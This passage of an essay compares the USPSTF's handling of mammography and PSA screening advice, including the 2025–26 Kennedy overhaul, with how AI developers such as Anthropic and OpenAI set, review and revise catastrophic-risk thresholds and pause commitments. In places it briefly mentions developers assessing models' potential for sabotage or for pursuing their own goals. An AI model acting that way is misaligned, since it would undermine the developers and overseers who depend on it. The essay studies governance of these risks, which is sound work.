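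Some of the criticism by Collman and colleagues is out of date, because OpenAI has replaced the framework they reviewed and Anthropic has rewritten its policy and begun publishing Risk Reports. The bioweapon estimates in the August report are the kind of number they asked for. But they also predicted that an honest total would show unacceptable risk, giving companies a reason not to calculate one. The published ratings are still mostly verbal and can't show whether that prediction is right.

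### Losses too large to weigh

Collman and colleagues observe that most human projects have bounded results. A bridge collapse, for example, won't kill a billion people. But they think AI development could end in human extinction, and a loss that large seems to outweigh everything else in the calculation.

If H is one million units, or $10 trillion, a pause is better than safeguards whenever the chance of danger is above about 1 in 10,500. With a prior of 10%, a negative result could lower the chance that far only if the test missed at most about one in 1,500 dangerous models. No current evaluation can be shown to have a miss rate that low, so the developer should pause whatever the result.

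This answer is uncomfortable for a company that wants to release a model, but it doesn't mean the method has failed. The pause follows from the numbers, so anyone who rejects it should say which number is wrong. H could reasonably be disputed. It is an average over everything that might happen if the model is dangerous, so a terrible outcome that is very unlikely even then may add less to it than it first appears. The figure may also suit one threat and not another. By thezvi's account, Anthropic considers it implausible that a pathogen alone would cause human extinction, which puts some limit on the loss from biological weapons. The February report is less reassuring about sabotage, since it gives priority to cases in which a model could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more.

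The cost of a pause could also be much larger than 20. If the model would help develop vaccines, a long delay might leave people more exposed to the next pandemic. Once the possible losses on both sides run into trillions of dollars, small changes in the guesses can reverse the result, so the calculation is not much help. A ceiling on the acceptable probability of catastrophe, of the kind Koessler and colleagues describe, is then more useful. It still requires an estimate of that probability, but not a dollar value for extinction.

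### Harm to people outside the decision

The developer bears most of the 1 or 20 units itself, while most of H falls on other people. Suppose the total H is 600, but the developer would bear only a tenth of it, through lawsuits and lost business. If it counted only its own losses, it would use an H of 60. It would then add safeguards after a positive result, when the full H justifies a pause, and do nothing after a negative result, when the full H justifies safeguards. It could make both mistakes even if its evaluation were excellent and it did the arithmetic honestly.

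Counting every loss equally, whoever bears it, fixes that error but doesn't answer the moral objection that the people at risk never agreed to be part of the calculation. Collman and colleagues ask how much remaining risk OpenAI "is willing to accept on humanity's behalf", and a positive total doesn't give a company the right to accept that risk for the people exposed to it.

The numbers can partly reflect this objection. If harm to people who did not consent counts double, H rises from 150 to 300, and the best choice after a positive result changes from safeguards to a pause. The weight is a moral judgment, so a developer that uses one should publish it, as the UK committee publishes its £20,000 figure. Some people may prefer a fixed limit on the risk to outsiders that no benefit to the company or its customers could override. The calculation would then only help to choose among the options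 within that limit.

### Competitors who keep going

In the invented case, a pause removes the whole expected loss, but it would remove less of it if a competitor soon released an equally dangerous model. Anthropic gives this possibility as the main reason its current policy no longer promises to bring its models' absolute risk down to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies do.

Suppose that, with H at 600 and a positive result, competitors would cause half of the expected loss of 200 units whatever the developer does. Pausing would then leave a loss of 120 units, made up of 20 for the pause and 100 from competitors. Safeguards would leave 121, consisting of 1 for the safeguards themselves, 20 from the developer's own model and 100 from competitors, so the pause is still slightly better. The competitors' 100 units belong in both totals because the developer's safeguards wouldn't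 stop competitors either. A developer that counted them only against the pause would be comparing 120 with 41, which unfairly favors safeguards. If competitors would cause 60% of the loss anyway, safeguards become the better choice, with a total of 137 units compared with 140 for the pause.

The objection is stronger if the pause itself makes things worse. A developer that falls behind may lose customers to a less careful company, as well as some of its ability to do safety research or influence regulation. In the case without competitors, a pause after a positive result leads to a loss of 20 units, and safeguards leave a loss of 41. The pause is therefore the better choice unless falling behind does more than 21 units of harm. A company that relies on this objection should say roughly how much harm it expects from losing its lead and how long the pause would last. A two-week pause, like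 the one OpenAI made in part of its training, would presumably set a developer back much less than an indefinite one.

Staying ahead can also do harm. Anthropic acknowledges in its February report that its work may speed up other developers, who can train on its models' outputs, learn from leaked methods or attract investment because its products sell. The company says it is unclear whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the overall risk, and calls these effects "meaningful caveats" to its low ratings. If a pause would slow competitors too, it would prevent more harm than in the simple case.

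Outside critics think Anthropic gives too much weight to its own lead. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement, published in November, that accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The accusation is serious, but it doesn't show that a pause by Anthropic alone would reduce the risk. That depends on what competitors would do, and the signatories and Anthropic evidently disagree about that.

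The policy does cover one case where the competition argument is weak. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed their precautions, and to delay development and release until it has done so. This promise would help most if several developers made it, but each would need to see enough of the others' safeguards to know when it applied.

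### Earlier triggers with milder responses

In the invented case, the probability that justifies a pause is 76 times the one that justifies safeguards, whatever H is, because the ratio depends only on what the two responses cost and how much they prevent. A single trigger for both would therefore come much too late for the safeguards or much too early for the pause.

A still milder response can have a lower trigger. Suppose that closer monitoring costs 0.1 units and removes 30% of the expected loss. With H at 60, monitoring is better than no action once p exceeds 0.6%, and safeguards become the better choice at 3%. After a negative result, the chance of danger is 1.4%, so the developer should monitor the model more closely instead of doing nothing. This resembles active surveillance for prostate cancer.

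At a trigger of 0.6%, the developer would closely monitor about 179 harmless models for each dangerous one. That is acceptable only because monitoring is so small a burden in this example, and even so, the 179 needless cases would add up to about 18 units, almost as much as a pause. If the monitoring slowed down every user or exposed private conversations, the trigger would have to be higher.

Anthropic similarly suggests in its policy that it may be sensible to supplement its threshold on automated research with thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding versions of the same precautions. It took this approach in October 2024 with its threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt. Because it had decided that the original level of ability didn't justify the full stricter standard, it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that called for more testing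 and faster preparation instead.

An early trigger also gives the developer time to build safeguards. If that takes six months, a developer that starts only once the safeguards are worthwhile will have to either go without them for those six months or hold back the model. Starting earlier will sometimes waste work, but the developer can stop if the next evaluation is reassuring.

METR's two findings about the August report are consistent with this idea. A company should cross an early-warning threshold while the risk is still low, so that it has time to prepare, but it can be difficult to get the company to admit that it has crossed. If crossing would force it to pause development, it has a reason to argue after every doubtful result that it hasn't crossed. It has less to lose by admitting that it might have if the first consequence is only closer monitoring and another round of tests.

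## Deciding who sets the threshold and how to answer opposition

A company that judges its own models has something to lose if it finds that one has crossed a threshold. Until recently, the USPSTF's members had little to lose from their findings. They are volunteers, traditionally from primary care and preventive medicine, and they earn nothing extra when more women have mammograms. This didn't make their advice more acceptable to the people who disliked it in 2009 and 2012.

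### The mammography advice of November 2009

The USPSTF published its new advice during the fight over what became the Affordable Care Act. For women aged 40 to 49, it wrote that it "recommends against routine screening mammography", and in the next sentence that the decision to start before 50 should be an individual one. Many people took in only the first sentence. The two together were the panel's usual way of expressing a C grade, which it defined at the time as advice against providing a service routinely.

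Republicans who opposed the health bill called the advice the beginning of rationing. Their argument was easy to make because the bill would tie insurance coverage to the panel's grades and the panel had just lowered one. The American College of Radiology, whose members read mammograms for a living, predicted many needless deaths and suggested that the real motive was to save money. The American Cancer Society kept recommending yearly mammograms from age 40. Among patient groups, Susan G. Komen for the Cure stayed with age 40, while the National Breast Cancer Coalition backed the panel.

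The charge of rationing doesn't fit the panel's account. The panel does not consider cost when it assigns a grade, and its leaders told a House subcommittee that December that they had first voted on the advice in 2008, before the bill existed. But the panel had published no draft, so outsiders saw advice for fewer mammograms appear without warning while Congress was arguing about how to pay for health care. The vice chair, Diana Petitti, conceded that the panel had communicated badly. The panel then voted to delete the first sentence and left the grade unchanged.

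Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary at the time, told women to carry on as before and stressed that the panel did not set federal policy. A few months later, the Affordable Care Act tied insurance coverage to the panel's grades, but the Senate had added an exception for breast cancer. Insurers were to follow the panel's most recent recommendations "other than those issued in or around November 2009". The 2002 recommendation, which gave mammograms a B grade from age 40, therefore still determined who got them free.

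This was a crude but open way to overrule a panel, because anyone could read what the panel advised and see that Congress had decided differently about payment. In national surveys, the share of women in their forties having mammograms did not fall over the next two years. The free coverage may have contributed, although a Gallup poll in November 2009 had already found that about three-quarters of women disagreed with the new advice.

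### Urologists and the 2012 advice on PSA testing

By the time the panel reconsidered PSA testing, it had begun to publish drafts. Its October 2011 draft gave the test a D, and so did the final version in May 2012. The American Urological Association said it was "outraged". Urologists objected that many men in the control group of the American trial had been tested anyway, that the European trial had not run long enough, and that a single grade for all men ignored those at higher risk, such as Black men. They also pointed out that the panel included no urologist.

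The urologists' first two objections held up, and both were part of the panel's case for raising the grade in 2018. Urologists perform the biopsies and operations that follow a high PSA result, but it would have been a mistake to dismiss all their objections as self-interest.

The association's position also turned out to be closer to the panel's than its statement suggested. In its 2013 guideline, the association advised against routine testing for average-risk men under 55 and for most men over 70. For those in between, it told doctors to discuss the choice with each man, much as the panel would five years later.

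Doctors followed this advice more than women had followed the mammography advice. The share of men aged 50 or over who reported a PSA test in the past year fell from about 38% in 2010 to 31% in 2013, possibly because a doctor can leave a blood test off an order form, whereas a woman who wants a mammogram will ask for one.

### What the panel changed

The USPSTF now works on a topic in roughly this order:

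1. It publishes a draft research plan, which lists the questions that the evidence review will try to answer, and takes comments for four weeks.
2. An outside research center reviews the evidence. Specialists in the disease comment on the plan and the review but do not vote.
3. The panel votes on a draft recommendation and publishes it with the draft review for another four weeks of comments.
4. It votes again, and the final version includes a section that replies to the main comments.

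The US Preventive Services Task Force also revised its grade definitions. Since 2012, a C grade has meant that doctors should offer a service selectively, which is much easier to accept than the earlier advice against offering it routinely.

The panel's explanations also became plainer. In an article for a government health website about the 2017 draft on PSA testing, Mathur describes what happens to 1,000 men who have the test. About 240 get a positive result, and 100 of those have cancer. If 80 have surgery or radiation, at least 60 suffer serious side effects, and one or two of the original 1,000 avoid dying of prostate cancer. Readers without statistical training can work out from these figures that at least 30 men are harmed for each death avoided.

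It is harder to show that any of this changed a decision. The panel has now taken four recommendations on these two cancers from draft to final version, two on PSA testing (2012 and 2018) and two on mammography (2016 and 2024), and each kept its main grade. The wording did change, as when the 2017 draft on PSA testing advised doctors to inform men about the benefits and harms and the final version described testing as an individual decision.

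One explanation is that the panel doesn't take the comments seriously. Another is that four weeks of comments rarely contain evidence that a systematic review has missed. Comments on the research plan might have more influence because they arrive before the reviewers have settled on their questions, but finding out would require a close comparison of many plans.

No study seems to isolate the effect on public trust. The closest thing to a test came in 2015, when the panel again proposed a C grade for women in their forties, this time with a published draft, a comment period and gentler language. Congress still passed a temporary law that December to keep the 2002 advice in force for insurance coverage, and it has renewed the law several times. The 2024 advice met less political resistance, but it recommended more screening, which most of the earlier critics had wanted.

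### The health secretary's authority over the panel

Until the 2020s, critics had argued with the panel's advice or legislated around it. A group of Texas employers then challenged its authority. They did not want to pay for HIV prevention drugs, which the panel had given an A grade, and they argued that its members had not been properly appointed to make binding decisions. In June 2025, in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management*, the Supreme Court ruled against them because the members answer to the health secretary, who can remove them at will and review their recommendations before they take effect. The ruling kept mammograms free for insured women and confirmed the health secretary's control over the panel.

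The secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., soon used that control. His department canceled the July 2025 meeting. A government shutdown prevented the November one, and the department postponed the March and July 2026 meetings. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Kennedy dismisses leaders of US Preventive Services Task Force*, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Kennedy wanted to dismiss all 16 members because he considered them too "woke". In May 2026 he removed the two leaders, John Wong and Esa Davis, whose terms had 10 and 22 months left.

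Meanwhile, the department had not let the panel publish its final update on cervical cancer screening. Michael Silverstein, a former chair, said he had not experienced such "government intrusion into scientific processes" in ten years on the panel (Neergaard, 2026, *RFK Jr. fires leaders of group that sets guidelines for preventive health*). HealthDay reports that Silverstein and Wong said officials had also blocked a recommendation endorsing self-testing as an alternative to Pap smears.

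The department argues that the panel needed reform. Kennedy told senators that the panel was "lackadaisical" and that he wanted it to meet more often and become transparent for the first time. He also wanted more members from specialties he thought were underrepresented, such as oncology, according to Scientific American. Axios' *Kennedy fires heads of task force that sets insurance coverage rules* (2026) quotes dismissal letters to the panel's two leaders, which call the decision administrative and unrelated to performance and invite both doctors to reapply.

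Some of this is hard to reconcile with the department's conduct. Kennedy wanted more meetings, but the department had postponed several. Neergaard notes that the panel already met in public, took comments on its drafts and published its evidence. The point about specialists is more serious, because urologists had said the same thing in 2012.

On September 17, Kennedy appointed eight members, half of the panel. Reuters' *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members* (2026) lists two heart specialists, a pediatric cancer doctor, a gastroenterologist, a radiologist, a pediatrician, a family physician and an expert in health finance. The panel had previously consulted specialists without giving them a vote. Aaron Carroll, president of the health policy organization AcademyHealth, defended that approach to Spotlight PA (2026), saying that a kidney doctor is valuable when the topic is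 kidney disease but brings no expertise to other topics. According to the College of American Pathologists' *HHS removes leaders of preventive services task force*, the American Medical Association had already asked the department to restore the old selection process, which emphasized prevention and primary care. *Senators question Kennedy on 'major break' from USPSTF appointment norms* (Gleeson, 2026) reports that 17 senators wrote to Kennedy with concerns about how open the application process had been.

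The new panel met on November 19 and 20. AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) gives a fairly favorable account of the members, old and new, who kept asking whether a service does more good than harm to people without symptoms. It also welcomes the livestream of much of the meeting, which was new. But some members said officials had edited the cervical cancer recommendation after the panel finished its work and removed references to race and ethnicity. When members asked to send the text back for public comment, officials told them the changes were editorial.

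Under the Supreme Court's reasoning, Kennedy could have reviewed the recommendation and openly rejected it. Readers would then have known who decided what, as they did when Congress set aside the 2009 advice. An edit published under the panel's name hides who made the change. The changes may have been minor, but, as AcademyHealth points out, outsiders can't tell without comparing the original and final texts.

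The other argument was over conflicts of interest. Four of the eight new members own stock in companies whose products the panel's decisions affect, according to waivers the *New York Times* obtained through a records request (Political Wire, *RFK Jr. Picks for Health Panel Own Drug Stocks*, 2026). Three of the four had to sit out the discussion of cervical cancer (Schwitzer, *Kennedy & crew’s chaos, conflicts of interest, mixed messages*, 2026). On the second day, the panel heard for two hours from three outside experts chosen by officials, all of whom disclosed advisory work for drug companies. The department says these presentations do not influence the panel's topics or conclusions. It will publish members' non-financial conflicts but not their financial ones, because it considers the forms confidential.

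Recusal keeps a member who owns shares out of one vote, but it also leaves the panel with one fewer voter. If the panel needs a cardiologist's knowledge, it could consult a cardiologist who doesn't vote, as it used to do.

### The campaign in Britain

British campaigners for prostate screening have mostly appealed to ministers, because ministers make the decision and the UK National Screening Committee only advises them. The Olympic cyclist Chris Hoy, who announced in 2024 that he had terminal prostate cancer, called for earlier testing of men with a family history of the disease. David Cameron, the former prime minister, said in November 2025 that he had been treated for prostate cancer, and he supported targeted screening. Charities including Prostate Cancer Research want a screening program for Black men and men with a family history.

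The campaign continued after ministers accepted the committee's narrower advice in June 2026. In late October, Prostate Cancer Research's *Prostate cancer debate puts pressure on Government to set out next steps* (2026) was still calling for a plan.

Personal testimony in such campaigns favors screening whatever the evidence shows. A man with an overdiagnosed cancer will usually believe that the test saved his life, and may say so in public, while the family of a man who died without being tested will naturally wish he had been. A committee that counted responses would therefore tend to hear that screening works, even if it did not. The stories are better evidence about values, such as how much incontinence a man would accept for a longer life, although men left incontinent by unnecessary treatment cannot know that it was unnecessary.

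### Who judges an AI developer's thresholds

Developers write their own capability thresholds, test their own models and decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Most of the people who can check the developer work for it or sit on its board.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust usually see a Risk Report only after the two executives have approved it, though they also receive any criticism from staff.

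Anthropic also plans to use outside reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to anyone there. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers. They receive a nearly unredacted report and have 30 days to publish their opinion, including on whether the public version leaves out too much. These conflict rules are stricter than those that now apply to the USPSTF, but the reviewers only comment on a decision, while the panel's members make one. Reviewers may also get the report after executives have approved it and up to a week after the board receives it, though the company says it will try to move the review earlier.

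The policy requires this outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes it crosses the threshold for automated research. In November, Anthropic judged that the company had met that threshold but that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not, so it is unclear whether the review is required yet. Anthropic has invited outside reviews anyway, and the trust can demand one at any time.

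About once a year, a separate review checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures but, by design, not whether the outcomes were good. Staff can check more, since at least 200 of them see the full Risk Reports and can report violations anonymously.

OpenAI's board has a clearer power to intervene. The internal committee that weighed the evidence on Astra advises management, which makes a decision that the board can reverse. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it also agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a safety committee of its nonprofit's board could halt a release. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, internal councils approve the response when a model nears a critical level, and the company aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that the company has not brought under control. Neither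 framework lets an outsider decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### What laws and agreements require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets companies set their own thresholds but makes those thresholds harder to ignore. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths.

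Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and disclose how much they used outside evaluators, though the law doesn't require them to use any. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty makes even vague commitments somewhat enforceable, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

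The EU's Code of Practice goes further on substance. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives developers a recognized way to comply with the AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk based on what their models can do, leave a safety margin, and justify why the remaining risk is acceptable. They must send a report to the EU's AI Office before putting a model on the market, and use independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Officials can read the full reports and ask questions, but the public may see only summaries, so an independent biologist who doubts a company's conclusion might never see its reasoning.

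The White House Accord, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is also voluntary. Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including the same three, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check. If they check only controls, they can tell whether a company followed its procedure but not whether its thresholds are set at the right level.

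### Which procedures are worth copying

Publishing a draft threshold for comment would reveal almost nothing secret, because the final version is public anyway, but it would take time. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, with gaps of 27 to 43 days between them. A four-week comment period would have filled two of those gaps completely.

A developer could take comments only on substantive changes and correct small errors at once. Someone would then have to decide which changes are small, which is what the USPSTF's members and the department's officials disagreed about in November. At Anthropic, the trust would judge this better than the executives who propose the changes. The company already publishes a record of the differences between versions, so outsiders could at least check the decision afterwards.

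A developer would need to read comments carefully, because testimony about AI safeguards is biased toward loosening them, the opposite of the bias in testimony about screening. A biologist whose question Claude Fable 5 refused knows what she lost, but people saved from an attack by a filter don't know it. If the developer went by the number of complaints, it would keep loosening its safeguards. Publishing replies to the comments helps because it forces the developer to answer the best argument on each side, and it takes only a few days of staff time.

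Comment periods would be too slow for deciding whether a particular model has reached a threshold, and the evidence may include details that would help an attacker. The old division between specialists who advise and generalists who vote looks more useful for these decisions. The engineers who built a model know the most about it but also have the most to lose from a pause. They could present the evidence to a small outside group whose members own no shares in the company, and the group would then vote.

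If 200 employees can read an unredacted Risk Report, adding ten outsiders bound by confidentiality would increase the number of readers by only 5%, which weakens the usual objection about secrecy. Finding those ten would probably be harder than keeping the report confidential, because few people understand these evaluations and have no ties to a developer. Anthropic says that no well-established organizations exist for this kind of review.

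A vote would not have to delay protection either. OpenAI restricted Astra 25 days before reaching its conclusion, and an outside group could have done its work in that time. If the group had then cleared the model, OpenAI would have lost a few weeks of full internal use.

Whoever appoints such a group should not be able to dismiss it at will. The USPSTF's members served staggered four-year terms so that no secretary could replace them all at once, but the terms did not protect the two leaders whom Kennedy removed. A developer could promise its reviewers fixed terms and let only the board or a trust remove them, with the reasons published. The developer would then risk having to keep a poor reviewer for a few years.

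A government panel would face a harder choice, between binding power and independence. The Supreme Court upheld the USPSTF's power over insurers because an official supervises the panel, so an American panel whose findings bound AI developers would probably need a supervisor too. A panel that only gave advice could be more independent, but a company or a minister could ignore its advice. In either case, the panel should be able to publish its own text before anyone else changes it. The panel could first remove details that could help an attacker, so publishing would not compromise secrecy and would add perhaps a day's delay.

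## Revising a threshold once it is in use

When the USPSTF gave PSA testing a D grade in 2012, a positive result usually led to a biopsy and often to surgery. The grade helped reduce the number of men tested and made doctors more cautious about treating the cancers they found. By 2018, the panel was evaluating a different practice from the one it had advised against.

### What followed the 2012 advice on PSA testing

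Along with the fall in testing after the advice, Halpern and colleagues reported in *JAMA Surgery* in 2017 that urologists performed about 29% fewer prostate biopsies and removed about 16% fewer prostates. This spared many men a needless procedure, as the panel had intended.

Any harm would take longer to appear. In 2022, Desai and colleagues reported in *JAMA Network Open* that among American men aged 45 to 74, the rate of prostate cancer that had already spread at diagnosis rose by about 5% a year from 2010 to 2018, after several years with little change. Many urologists blamed the D grade for the increase.

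The timing doesn't fit that explanation very well, because the rise began two years before the grade. Some doctors may have cut back on testing after the panel's 2008 advice on older men or the first trial results in 2009, but a rise in 2010 would still be early, since a missed tumor usually takes years to spread. Better scans could also have found small metastases that doctors used to miss.

Comparing hospitals gives stronger evidence than comparing years. A 2022 study in *JAMA Oncology* by Bryant and colleagues used records from 128 facilities that treat American veterans. Between 2005 and 2019, the share of men tested fell from 47% to 37%, and metastatic diagnoses rose from 5.2 to 7.9 per 100,000. Where testing was ten percentage points higher, metastatic diagnoses were about 9% lower five years later. By that estimate, the fall in testing would have raised metastatic diagnoses by about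 10%, only about a fifth of the actual 52% increase. Errors in recording who was screened could, however, make the link look weaker than it is.

Counts of advanced diagnoses also exaggerate the harm of less testing. Suppose a man has a tumor that will spread whatever his doctors do. If a PSA test finds it early, the registry records a localized cancer and keeps that entry when the cancer spreads. If the tumor is found only after it has spread, the registry records an advanced cancer. Less testing therefore produces more advanced diagnoses even among men whom testing would not have helped.

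Deaths are a better guide. The American Cancer Society's 2025 statistics show that the death rate from prostate cancer fell by only 0.6% a year over the previous decade, compared with 3% to 4% a year in the 1990s and 2000s. Less testing may have contributed to this slowdown, but so may slower gains from better treatment. Since the European trial found fewer metastatic cancers among men invited for screening, less testing probably caused some of the increase in metastatic cancers, though nobody has shown that it caused most of it.

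### A safer response lowers the threshold

The panel didn't have to settle this dispute in 2018. It based the C grade largely on longer follow-up of the European trial and on the growth of active surveillance for low-risk cancers. That growth has continued. Cooperberg and colleagues found in 2023 that the share of low-risk patients on surveillance in a large American registry rose from about 27% in 2014 to 60% in 2021. (The panel's earlier figure of 40% came from different practices.)

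MRI also made the step before diagnosis safer. In the PRECISION trial, published in 2018, Kasivisvanathan and colleagues randomly assigned 500 men with suspected prostate cancer to either a standard biopsy or an MRI scan, followed by a biopsy only if the scan looked suspicious. In the MRI group, 28% of the men avoided a biopsy. Doctors found cancers that needed attention in 38% of the MRI group, compared with 26% of the standard biopsy group, and harmless-looking cancers in 9%, compared with 22%. The trial appeared two months before the panel's final statement, probably too late to influence the grade.

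Such changes can considerably alter the action threshold, given earlier as C ÷ (C + B). In the example with overdiagnosis, a needless biopsy did 1 unit of harm, half of the cancers found were harmless, and treating a harmless one was as bad as three needless biopsies. The threshold was a 25% chance of cancer. If doctors monitor the harmless cancers instead, and monitoring is only as bad as one needless biopsy, the average benefit of finding a cancer rises from 3 to 4 and the threshold falls to 20%. If MRI then spares 28% of the men who would have had a needless biopsy, C falls to 0.72 and the threshold to about 15%, ignoring the burden of the scan.

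A man with an 18% chance of cancer should then have the scan, although previously he should not have had it. Neither his risk nor the accuracy of his blood test has changed, so a panel that reconsiders its threshold only when the test improves would miss the need for this revision. Panels also need to keep checking that the response is safer, since many men who start on surveillance are eventually treated anyway.

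Developers should likewise extend AI safeguards to models that are less likely to be dangerous when the safeguards become less burdensome. In the invented example with a possible loss of 60 units, safeguards with a burden of 1 unit were worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeded 2.1%. If the burden is a twentieth as large, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. The extra computing needed for Anthropic's weapons classifiers fell by about the same proportion, although computing is only part of their burden.

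A threshold should also rise if the response turns out to be more burdensome than expected. Anthropic made this kind of argument about pausing in 2026. Its argument deserves more suspicion than the one about MRI, because the company would itself bear much of the burden it is estimating.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and the company would pause if the safeguards for the next level weren't ready in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, points out that a footnote always allowed exceptions. At first these covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe.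 From the second version, Anthropic could also relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Sets safety levels and the pause commitment |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Separates capability thresholds from safeguards; adds a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programs; splits the AI research threshold in two |
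| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment; separates company plans from advice to the industry |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarifies what doubling the rate of progress means |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Rewords the threshold for novel weapons |
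| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Rewords the AI research threshold; narrows access to full Risk Reports |

Before issuing version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed several lapses. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late. In one area, it had not designed its tests to provide the required safety buffer, which was meant to give warning before a model's effective compute grew sixfold. The new version extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six and dropped the sixfold figure.

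Both changes made the policy easier to follow just after Anthropic had failed to follow it. The stated reasons are still plausible. Testing every three months had led staff to favor frequent tests over thorough ones, and nobody knew how to predict such a buffer reliably. The company published its lapses alongside the changes, so readers could judge whether the two were connected.

The timing of version 2.2 is harder to defend. The ASL-3 security standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need the standard. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's filters, so a few employees able to steal the model hardly affected the risk.

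A later account by Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy, suggests another reason. In *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026), he recalls that some people at the company had believed the standard was meant to stop even sophisticated employees with authorized access, which he thinks would have been unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic may have been right about the risk, but it also removed a requirement it probably couldn't have met.

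### The rewrite of February 2026

From March 2025, the lower of Anthropic's two AI research thresholds, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The higher, AI R&D-5, was the ability to dramatically accelerate AI progress. If a model reached the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

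On February 10, 2026, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4. It added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that the necessary judgments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 with a single threshold close to the old AI R&D-5.

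Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models were available before the studies finished. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, it thought one company might be unable to meet the higher standards alone. In a report, the research organization RAND described the strictest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

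The company acknowledged that it could instead have made the higher standards, which it had not yet defined, easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose. It divided the policy into measures it planned to take regardless of what its rivals did and stronger ones it recommended for everyone. It also introduced regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding public goals that it would grade itself on.

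### Karnofsky's defense of the rewrite

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, for which he takes significant responsibility. He says the policies were meant to push companies to build safeguards quickly, to test measures that laws might later require, and to create agreement about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never a core aim. He concedes that many people understood the old policy as a promise to pause alone if necessary, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

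He thinks the policy worked best when its goals were difficult but achievable. Making models hard to misuse for weapons required teams across the company to run classifiers, update them and handle customer complaints, and he doubts this would have happened without something like the policy. But he saw no plausible way to protect models from state hackers by the time they reached the higher thresholds without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down almost as much. Staff had to choose between ambitious projects that would probably fail and small improvements that would not be enough.

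If Anthropic had declared after testing that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a damaging pause that he thinks would have had little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

Karnofsky also explains why Anthropic didn't wait until the old rule was about to require a pause. He thought the rule was already distorting the company's work, and that dropping it at the last moment would send rivals a worse message than a considered revision. He also didn't expect Anthropic to cause useful alarm by publicly declaring that it was using its exception. Nine months after applying ASL-3 to Opus 4, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, so he feared that outsiders would see a pause as a false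 alarm.

### The case against dropping the pause

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favorably. They think it is better for a company to admit that it won't keep a commitment than to leave the commitment in place, and they value the Risk Reports, especially because these cover models used only inside the company. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. For future safeguards, the company used to start with strong requirements and could relax them if rivals did less. It now starts with weaker requirements and strengthens them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

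Williams and Freund still think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps a response from regulators. Anthropic will probably attract less attention if it admits a high risk in a Risk Report and justifies going ahead. Williams and Freund worry less about this than other critics do, partly because they never expected Anthropic to pause, which reflects poorly on voluntary commitments in general.

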